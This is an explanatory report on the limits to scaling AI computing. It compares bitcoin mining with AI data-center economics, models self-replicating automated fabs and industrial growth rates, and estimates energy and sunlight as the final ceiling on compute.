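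These companies are still a minority. Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's second survey had allocated any electricity to AI, although more than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it. The main obstacle was the cost of construction. According to The Energy Mag, a mining site may also have a grid connection but lack the fiber, water or engineering design that an AI data center needs.

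Mining sites are also limited. If AI companies took over all 22 GW of power that miners use worldwide, they could run about 18 GW of servers, less than Patel expected them to add in 2026 alone.

### What a grid connection is worth

Miners and AI companies want the same grid connections, so the leases show roughly how much more AI companies will pay for them than miners. The table compares the yearly income from one gigawatt of site power when it is used for mining and for AI. It assumes that miners run S21 XP machines on electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour, and that an AI site needs 1.2 watts for each watt of IT power.

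| Use of the site | Revenue | Electricity bill | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, at November 2 rates | $0.89 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Mining, at December 6 rates | $0.51 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.12 billion |
| AI lease on Riot's terms | $1.65 billion | Tenant pays | $1.65 billion |

The owner's share also has to cover equipment. Construction for the AI tenant would cost about $5 billion per gigawatt of site power. If Riot financed all of it at 10% over the 15 years, the payments would be about $0.66 billion a year. That leaves roughly $1 billion a year for the land, the connection and early delivery. After paying for machines and other expenses, a miner would have at most about $0.2 billion left at November rates and nothing at December rates.

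A price of $1 billion per gigawatt a year suggests that AI companies expect power to be scarce in 2027 and 2028, when Riot is due to deliver, but not that they expect it to be the only scarce input. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of servers rented at the usual rate earns about $3.5 billion a year more than it costs. If power were the only limit, owners of powered sites could demand most of that difference, but Riot's tenant appears to be paying about a third of it.

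The comparison depends on the tenant paying for 15 years. It also applies to a site that already has a large grid connection, which is worth more than a place in the queue for one.

### Where mining is a poor guide to AI

Bitcoin miners compete for shares of the same revenue. If every miner doubled its machines, the industry would produce the same number of coins and use twice the electricity. Competition pushes spending on electricity toward the total revenue, but miners as a group can't keep spending more than they earn. AI companies, by contrast, can sell the output of additional computing. Prices may fall as they add more, but customers can also find new uses, so no fixed sum limits the industry's growth.

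AI hardware also costs far more per watt than mining hardware. Computing equipment for a gigawatt of AI servers costs at least $30 billion, compared with $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion for a gigawatt of mining machines, so leaving AI servers idle wastes much more capital. Once the servers are installed, their owner should keep them running until electricity costs around $1,700 per megawatt-hour, when the power bill would equal the whole $12 billion rent. The owner of an S21 XP mining machine should have switched it off at $59 per megawatt-hour on December 6.

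Miners can therefore earn money by cutting their power use when asked. The companies in the first Cambridge survey cut their use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023, and Riot received $24.7 million in credits for reducing its power use in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about a fifth of its mining revenue. Some AI work can also wait, but chatbot users expect an answer at any hour. A training run stops if part of its network fails, whereas mining machines work independently and lose little from a brief interruption.

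### Could AI's costs come to look like mining's?

Electricity cost 9% of a good Bitcoin mining machine's revenue at the peak in 2021 and 77% of an S21 XP's revenue in December 2026, at $45 per megawatt-hour. Over those five years, machines became plentiful, the mining reward halved in 2024, and total hashing grew about sevenfold. AI has no scheduled cut in revenue, so electricity would reach a similar share of its revenue only if hardware became much cheaper and there was enough competition to push prices down toward costs.

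In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of AI servers costs about $0.59 billion a year in electricity and $7.9 billion in other expenses. For electricity to make up half the total, as it does in mining, those other expenses would have to fall by 93%, or electricity would have to cost about $1,100 per megawatt-hour.

Lower chip prices would not be enough to make electricity the main cost of AI computing. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75%. If competition cut the price of all computing hardware by that much, to $7.5 billion per gigawatt, and slower progress in chips led owners to keep them for ten years instead of five, the hardware would cost $0.75 billion a year. The building and its cooling and electrical systems would cost another $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion a year, using Van Nieuwerburgh's figures and a life of 15 to 20 years. Even before counting interest and staff, electricity would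 be less than 30% of the total.

Even if the computers were free, an AI data center's building would still cost more than its electricity. To reach mining's cost structure, AI would need buildings almost as simple as those miners use, and customers who accepted the interruptions that come with them.

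## Could automated fabs build more fabs, and how fast?

A fab could not build another fab, however automated, because it makes only chips. A new fab needs lithography tools, mirrors, pumps, pure chemicals, concrete and electricity, so a whole industrial economy would have to copy itself. If AI and robots could do all the work in such an economy, leading-edge chip capacity might eventually double every one to two years. The first doubling would probably take at least three years, because suppliers would have to expand before the fabs could.

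### A machine in a sea of parts

In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. According to Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he died in 1957 without publishing most of this work, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed many of the manuscripts.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's simplest self-replicating machine. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. When the duplicate is complete, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. Because the machine first follows the tape and then copies it, it doesn't need what skeptics had argued it would: a description of itself that contains a description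 of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts, though, and he saw that self-reproduction would be trivial if the parts were complex enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise finished.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would start as a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon and grow using only local materials, rather than ready-made parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe mining robots that would deliver soil to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. A second section would turn those elements into parts and electronics, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make foundations for the next ring of the factory.

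Robert Freitas later estimated that such a factory could make 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest, which he called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, so the factory could copy itself only with imported chips.

### Why closure decides the matter

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-reproducing system can make. Suppose a system doubles every year and makes 99% of its essential parts. Outside suppliers make the other 1%, and they can initially supply ten times what the system needs, with output growing 10% a year. For almost four years, this supply doesn't limit the system's growth. Then the system's needs catch up with the supply, and the system can grow only 10% a year. After ten years it is 26 times its original size, whereas with full closure it would be about 1,000 times.

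Cutting the outside share to 0.5% would allow one more doubling before growth returned to 10%. To keep growing quickly, the system has to make the last part itself or do without it.

For leading-edge chips, the outside parts include ASML's EUV tools. If ASML kept raising its output by 30% a year, as it plans to do in 2027, leading-edge chip production would eventually grow at about that rate, apart from gains in tool speed. It would double every 2.6 years, no matter how many robots were building fabs.

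Automating ASML would not be enough, because it depends on Zeiss for mirrors and on thousands of other suppliers. Patel calls the mirror work "quite artisanal", since ASML needs only about a thousand mirrors a year. A few Japanese companies make most of the photoresist for EUV. Lithography tools also contain chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC uses lithography tools to make chips. A system with this kind of loop could still make all its own parts, but losing one link can stop the rest. Patel estimates that without Taiwan, the world might add 10 or 20 GW of AI computing a year at the end of the decade instead of hundreds.

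Robot production has a similar bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a joint move accurately, limits humanoid robot output to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the current level. Most robot parts are not in short supply, and Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Robots also need efficient, leading-edge chips, so building millions of robots would take some wafers away from data centers.

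### The growth formula

For a system with full closure, the growth rate depends on how much it produces and how much of that it puts back:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate

An economy roughly like today's produces $0.40 a year per dollar of capital (factories, machines and infrastructure) and reinvests 20% of that output, which adds 8% to its capital each year. Depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, is 5%, so the economy grows 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.03).

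Suppose an automated economy produced $0.90 a year per dollar of capital, reinvested all of it, and lost 10% of its capital to wear each year. It would grow 80% a year, compounded continuously, and double in about 10 months. If it reinvested only half its output, it would grow at 35% and double in two years. Output per dollar of capital could rise to this level because the economy would stop adding houses and offices and would run its machines day and night.

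The formula assumes that new capital starts work immediately. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, corrects for delays in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles from 2026. In his simplest model, which ignores wear:

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time if the rate without delay is 80% | Doubling time if it is 160% |
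|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no delay between spending and output, but cuts it by less than a third if the delay is two years. Fabs typically have long delays, although the average delay per dollar is shorter than the time a fab takes to reach full output, because companies spend the money gradually during construction.

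### Where the one-year estimates come from

Several researchers think a fully automated economy could double in about a year. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories double about once a year with existing physical technology. Finally, microscopic machines build things molecule by molecule and double in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same three stages and the case for weekly doubling.

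The figure for the third stage is based on trends in manufacturing costs and on how quickly organisms reproduce. Organisms prove that very fast copying is physically possible, but we can't infer from them when engineers could match it, and no organism makes anything like a processor.

A second Forethought paper from 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more fabs. Better software could take effect first because it can run on existing chips. New chip designs have to be manufactured, and new fabs have to be built and equipped. Building more fabs is therefore the slowest of the three to start, though the paper argues that it could eventually become very fast.

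Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made a similar case in podcast interviews in 2023 and 2024. He expected automated industry to double in a year or less. To support this, he pointed to fast-breeding organisms and argued that car factories could switch to making robots, much as American car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War.

Binder gives the most detailed calculation. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds data on how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. In that mix, every industry's output exactly covers three uses:

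output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time. These results assume that plants run around the clock, with realistic time for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 79% | 11 months |
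| Mining costs more and the economy moves off fossil fuels | 70% | 12 months |
| Buildings are delayed by 6 months and equipment by 1 | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

Today's economy could not start at that pace, because it makes too few machines and too little metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start from a small base.

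Binder also thinks that better use of known methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Companies without human workers would need no offices or driver's cabs. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to methods from as early as 1947 that used more labor and less machinery. Some inputs to this estimate are rough, including guesses generated by an AI model about how far each type of equipment could be simplified. The older methods would help little with making leading-edge chips, because nobody knew how to make them in 1947.

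### Does the model hide the chips?

A reader of the first part objected that leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding more. He added that he hadn't examined this in detail and that a larger category in his tables might obscure the problem. The reader answered that the shortage might come at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

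Binder's assumptions imply that replacing human workers would take surprisingly few chips. He assumes that a server with eight GPUs can do the work of about 130 people. Replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would then take 1.2 million servers drawing about 15 GW, half of what Patel expected the world to add in 2026. But this relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be a hundred times too low or too high. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, replacing the same workers would take 1,500 GW, more than the US grid can generate, and chips would be the binding limit.

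Binder's reply is convincing for steel and robots if his estimate of computing needs is about right, but it is less convincing for AI computing itself. The tables describe 2017, before EUV was in mass production, and they put advanced processors in the same category as the cheapest chips. They also measure importance by cost, and EUV tools are such a small part of the cost of AI computing that a model based on average costs can easily miss a shortage of them. The rest of the economy could double every year while leading-edge chip production grew only as fast as ASML could supply EUV tools.

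### What people still do in and around fabs

Robots have been making robots since about 1980. In September 1980, the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising about $70 million of output in the first year. Fanuc planned to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number, Freitas and Zachary report. They expected cheaper robots to increase demand for robots, leading to "superautomation". A Japanese government study from the 1970s had imagined a factory where 10 people would do the work of 750, and listed "self-reproduction" among its goals.

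Fanuc became one of the world's largest robot makers, but its robots did not build more robots on their own. The company had automated machining and assembly, but it still bought materials and parts from other companies, and people designed the products, fixed breakdowns and built the next factory.

In modern fabs, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between tools in sealed pods, and software decides where each batch goes next. Few people handle wafers, yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom maintain tools, develop processes or find out why chips fail. Samsung reportedly aims to run fabs without people by 2030, but people would still have to build them.

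Construction and installation are much less automated than wafer handling. Workers weld many miles of very clean pipe, level each tool and connect it to gas, water, power and vacuum lines. ASML's specialists rebuild each EUV tool on site. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and production started in late 2024. A shortage of skilled installers can threaten a schedule even when money and tools are available, but a company can ease it by bringing in experienced workers from elsewhere.

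### Can machines learn the craft?

Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a machine under competent control can already do skilled work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons also use them to operate. AI systems have learned to fold laundry and assemble boxes from recordings of people controlling robots.

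Polishing an EUV mirror is much harder than folding laundry, and robots would have few recordings of it to learn from. But machines already do the most precise motions in a fab, and much of the remaining human work is diagnosis, which AI may learn sooner than manual skills. Once one robot had learned to install an EUV tool, its maker could copy the software to thousands of others. However, the companies with the best training data may be unwilling to share it, because their know-how protects them from competitors.

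Binder also argues that a few leftover human tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could do the last one. This is the closure calculation with a large initial supply of workers. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn in a few months, but works badly for EUV optics if only a thousand people know how to make them.

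### Experiments that take three months

An advanced wafer takes about 90 days to go through a fab. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to see how it affects the finished chips. If raising yields required eight such trials in a row, it would take about two years, however clever the engineer was.

AI could shorten this by running many trials in parallel, simulating some of them, or testing only the few steps that a change affects. Wafers spend much of the 90 days waiting for tools, so a fab could also finish them sooner by keeping spare tools, but it would then need more capital per wafer. Binder assumes that AI could cut both the wafer cycle and the time to get a new fab running to about a third of their current lengths. He also assumes that AI could shorten, but not eliminate, the period in which yields gradually improve.

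On those assumptions, a production ramp that now takes one to two years would take four to eight months. Adding six months for construction, the time Tesla took to build a car factory in Shanghai, gives 10 to 14 months for a new fab. A fab is harder to build than a car factory, and its tool suppliers would have to expand just as quickly. Once the suppliers caught up, fab capacity could therefore double in one to two years, but doubling much faster would require a new way of making chips.

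### Ore, diminishing returns and permits

Metal ores look like a minor obstacle. Binder estimates that doubling the existing capital stock would require about as much copper as people have ever mined. The typical grade of ore at new mines would fall from about 0.5% copper to 0.37%, and mining each ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment. But mining is only about 1% of output in his model, and aluminum can replace copper in many uses. For chips, purity is more of a problem than quantity. Most of the quartz used in the crucibles for growing silicon crystals comes from the area around one town in North Carolina.

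Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a more general economic objection, that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife-edge" assumption that doubling capital exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows. That is true in the long run, but the slowdown can take a long time. If output rises with capital to the power of 0.9, output per unit of capital falls only by half while capital grows a thousandfold. At a power of 0.7, it falls by almost 90%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how scarce the inputs are that nobody can multiply. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of such models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated.

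*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* is an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026). A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted it wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and removes most permit delays.

On permits, Binder argues that governments could slow such growth but would struggle to stop it, because if one state or country refused, the factories would go to another, which would soon be much richer. That may be true of steel mills and robot plants, which many countries can build, but leading-edge chips depend on companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, so any one of those governments could delay everyone else for years. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and strong reasons to replace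 ASML's tools, but it still can't produce comparable tools in volume.

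## Would energy then be the ultimate limit on computing?

Energy would probably be the last limit on how much computing the Earth can hold, because machines can build more fabs and power plants but can't make more sunlight. That limit is very far away. Using even 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 15 doublings from the 30 GW of AI chips that existed at the end of 2025. Before then, chips, permits or a lack of demand could easily limit computing more than energy does.

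### From free labor to the price of electricity

Altman told the Senate committee in May 2025 that robots will eventually make chips and network equipment cheaper and cheaper, "but an electron is an electron", so the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The next month he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity as robots come to run the whole supply chain, from mines and trucks to factories, and build more robots, fabs and data centers.

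The price of a chip today pays for wages, profits, tools and materials, and the prices of those tools and materials include the wages and profits of their own suppliers. If machines did all the work and competition removed the profits, only the cost of raw materials and energy would be left. The cost of common materials is also largely the cost of energy. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder notes that the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio.

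Musk holds a similar view. In an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called energy "the true currency" because no government can create it by passing a law. He expects AI and robots to break away from the ordinary economy once they mine their own materials and make their own chips and solar panels. He also predicted in the interview that money will disappear (Fortune, 2025).

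In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, the AI researcher Luccioni (2025) replied to Altman that AI needs less concentration of power rather than more energy. She criticizes the industry's pursuit of ever-bigger models. Smaller models would postpone an energy shortage but wouldn't change which input runs out last.

### Power plants are machines too

Robots that can build a fab can also build a solar farm, which is much simpler. Solar farms burn no fuel, so the cost of their electricity is mostly the cost of panels, batteries and installation, which automation would also make cheaper. This counts against Altman's argument that automation would make chips cheaper while electricity stays expensive.

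Kamath raised this with Musk, saying that solar-powered satellites would make energy free and abundant too. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, which doesn't address the point. Altman came close to making the same objection at the Senate hearing. When Senator John Curtis asked how to protect households from higher bills, Altman said that if adding generation is easy and profitable, "the market will do that", according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*.

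Altman also combined two claims in his testimony: that energy will become most of the cost of AI, and that it will limit how much AI there can be. Either could be true without the other. Bitcoin miners can usually buy more electricity, even though it is most of their running cost. Some data centers can't get the electricity they need for AI, although it is a small part of the total cost.

### One industry that builds both

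A simple model has one industry that makes chips and power plants and can move its robots freely between them. Let c be the cost of a gigawatt of computing and p the cost of the power supply for it. Because spare chips and spare power are both useless, the industry moves robots to whichever is short until the two are level, then adds both at the same rate:

share of new investment going to power = p ÷ (c + p)

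growth rate = (yearly output per gigawatt − yearly wear) ÷ (c + p)

The table uses the usual rent of $12 billion a year as the output and assumes the industry reinvests all of it. Chips last five years and power plants last thirty.

| Cost of computing per GW | Cost of its power supply | Share of new investment going to power | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $4 billion | 7% | 3% |
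| $50 billion | $2 billion | 4% | 4% |
| $25 billion | $4 billion | 14% | 24% |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | 50% | 138% |

(AI computing grows much faster than the first row today because companies also spend money that they have borrowed or earned elsewhere.)

In this model, neither chips nor power is the binding limit for long, because resources can move freely between the two industries. Growth depends on the combined cost of chips and power, so halving the cost of power has little effect while chips cost twelve times as much as power. Real industries can't move resources so freely, and the delays would make the bottleneck alternate between chips and power.

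The balance between chips and electricity ends permanently only when producing one of them requires something that no machine can make. If the industry ran out of places to put solar panels, additional chips would be worthless, and the owners of the panels and the land could charge nearly everything that customers would pay for computing. Altman's second claim would then be true, but electricity would be very expensive.

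### How far would the cost of chips have to fall?

A gigawatt of computing costs about $50 billion, and a gigawatt of generation costs $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. A gigawatt of servers needs 1.6 or 1.7 GW of generation. At the middle of that price range, computing would have to become about 12 times cheaper before it cost the same as the generation it needs.

Automation would make power plants cheaper too, so the cost of computing would have to fall 12 to 20 times further than the cost of power. Cheaper chips alone could not do this, because the data center building costs about $11 billion per gigawatt. The cost of computing per gigawatt is also rising, because buyers will pay more for each watt when it does more computing. Huang estimates $60 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's later systems.

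The best reason to expect the power supply to eventually cost as much as the computers is that it weighs far more. Nvidia's current racks weigh about 10,000 tons per gigawatt of power they draw. The solar panels needed to run a gigawatt of racks day and night would weigh about 200,000 tons, not counting batteries. If machines ever reduced all prices to the cost of materials and the energy to process them, the power supply might well cost more than the computers. But a ton of chips requires far purer materials and far more elaborate tools than a ton of solar panels, so it would probably remain much more expensive for a long time.

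### Fuel, land and sunlight

Fuel would run short first. Supplying a constant terawatt (1,000 GW) from efficient gas plants would take about 40% of the world's current natural gas production, and a terawatt is only five doublings from 30 GW. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal is plentiful, but he expects burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Nuclear reactors could supply a much larger economy but take a long time to build.

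Solar power needs land instead of fuel. In his interview with Musk, Dwarkesh Patel said that a terawatt of constant power would take 4 terawatts of panels, covering about 1% of the land in the United States. Binder assumes that a square meter of panel at a sunny site delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Generating 1% of that, or 1,200 terawatts, would take 30 million square kilometers of solar panels at Binder's 40 watts per square meter. That is about the area of Africa, or a fifth of all land. Panels on all the land would supply about 6,000 terawatts.

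Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy, not raw materials, to determine how many machines the Earth can support. They point out that the human body is a very capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant. They think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The lower figure would mean about 20,000 terawatts, more than three times what Binder's panels could supply from all the world's land.

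Nearly all electricity ends up as heat. Nuclear plants also release about two joules of waste heat for every joule of electricity they generate. Generating 1,200 terawatts of nuclear electricity would therefore warm the Earth roughly three times as much as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because much of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

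### Fifteen doublings

The number of doublings from 30 GW to 1% of absorbed sunlight is:

log₂(1,200 terawatts ÷ 0.03 terawatts) = log₂(40,000) = 15.3

The table converts doublings into years at three growth rates. Today's economy doubles about every 23 years. Chip production would double every 2.6 years if EUV tool output grew 30% a year. Several researchers expect a fully automated economy to double in about a year.

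| Power used for AI computing | Doublings from 30 GW | Years at 23 per doubling | Years at 2.6 per doubling | Years at 1 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US electricity use (0.5 terawatts) | 4 | 94 | 11 | 4 |
| Average world electricity use (3.3 terawatts) | 7 | 160 | 18 | 7 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1,200 terawatts) | 15 | 350 | 40 | 15 |
| Solar panels on all land (6,000 terawatts) | 18 | 410 | 46 | 18 |

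AI computing was already growing at close to the fastest of these speeds in 2026. Dylan Patel forecast more than 200 GW by the end of 2028, which would be nearly three doublings in three years. But AI has grown this quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, electricians and electricity. By the seventh doubling, it would use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2025. For AI to keep growing at that pace, the entire energy industry would have to double as often as computing did, and it has never come close to doubling every year.

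Better chips would allow nearly eight more doublings of computing from the same sunlight if they reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional designs, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. Far more sunlight is available in space. Musk talks about using a millionth of the Sun's output, which he puts at roughly 100,000 times the world's electricity generation. That much power is actually closer to 100 million times the world's generation, and about 18 doublings beyond 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

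### How quickly can solar power copy itself?

The supply of sunlight limits the level of computing, but it says little about how fast computing could grow before reaching that level. The growth rate depends on how quickly each part of the economy can reproduce itself. For energy, the basic measure is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy that went into building it:

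maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If all their electricity went into making more panels, the number of panels could double about every eight months. No economy that relies on such panels could grow faster than this for long, however cheap everything else became.

Binder calculated payback times for every industry in the US tables that he used earlier in the series. In an economy that runs on solar power, electricity has the longest, at 1.6 years. Machine tools take about a month, and computing takes ten days. (The figure for computing means that computers need ten days to do all the calculation that goes into replacing them, not that fabs could replace the chips in ten days.)

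These results support Altman's view more than the two-sector model does. In Binder's calculation, an automated economy using today's mix of energy could double every seven months, but one running on solar power would need 17 months. But making energy free would only shorten the seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The tables group all chips together, so they can't show whether EUV tools would be a tighter limit.

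Solar power could also copy itself much faster than it does now. Most of the material in a panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder told Moorhouse that a fast-growing economy is better served by cheap, disposable infrastructure. He designed a panel to last one year, made of plastic film similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Workers or robots would staple it to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter and uses two thin layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light very strongly.

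With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, this system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Binder finds that it could double every 16 days, after including production delays and the energy needed to build the factories. That is an estimate of what physics might allow rather than a forecast. Nobody yet makes these solar cells at large scale, a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and Binder relied on an AI model to work out much of the equipment.

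If power supply could double every 16 days, it would grow about 50-fold in the 90 days a wafer spends in a fab, so chips would be the slower part. Even if the solar estimate is ten times too optimistic, power would double in less than half a year, while building a new fab would take 10 to 14 months on favorable assumptions. Binder also thinks chips and robots could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer.

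Making chips takes relatively little energy. Even at 5 megawatt-hours each, the 231,000 logic and memory wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin systems would take about 1.2 terawatt-hours, which the finished servers would use in two months. Building fabs is more energy-intensive. Binder estimates that semiconductor plants have to run for 235 days before they have used as much energy in production as went into building them, compared with 38 days for aluminum plants.

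### What could stop computing before sunlight does?

Mineral shortages would probably change how solar panels are designed rather than stop solar power from growing. Binder's system would use up the known reserves of cesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts. At 1,200 terawatts, it would need about 1.06 billion tons of copper, slightly more than today's reserves of 980 million tons. But seawater contains iodine, other solar cells work without cesium, and aluminum can replace much of the copper. The wafers for 1,200 terawatts of chips would contain only about 35 million tons of silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust.

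Chipmaking tools look like a more serious obstacle, but they limit how fast computing can grow rather than how large it can become, because no law of physics prevents building more of them. If chips still lasted five years, 1,200 terawatts of computing would need 240,000 GW of new chips every year just to replace old ones. At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, that would take 840,000 tools, or 1,200 times as many as Dylan Patel expects to exist in 2030.

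Political permission could limit both. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about covering Nevada in solar panels, Musk told him to try getting the permits. Musk said solar power would have been much easier for his own data center without American tariffs of several hundred percent on imported panels, and Fortune quotes him making a similar complaint in January 2026. A single election can change tariffs, but people may never agree to cover an area the size of Africa with panels. If they don't, computing on Earth will stay below what sunlight allows.

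Demand could also run out. Musk told Kamath that AI will eventually satisfy every want humans can think of, after which AI and robots will do things for each other. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated this to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, saying that AI and robots will "run out of things to do for humans". Dividing 1,200 terawatts among eight billion people would give each person 150 kilowatts, enough to run a rack of 72 GPUs day and night. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips drew less than 4 watts per person.

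A reader of the first part of Binder's series made the same point about the whole economy, asking who would buy a new car every other day. Another replied that growth doesn't need consumers, because countries could keep expanding to win an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. Computing could also grow without consumers. People's own needs would probably stop growing long before computing used all the available sunlight, so it would approach that limit only if governments, companies or AI systems wanted far more of it for their own purposes.
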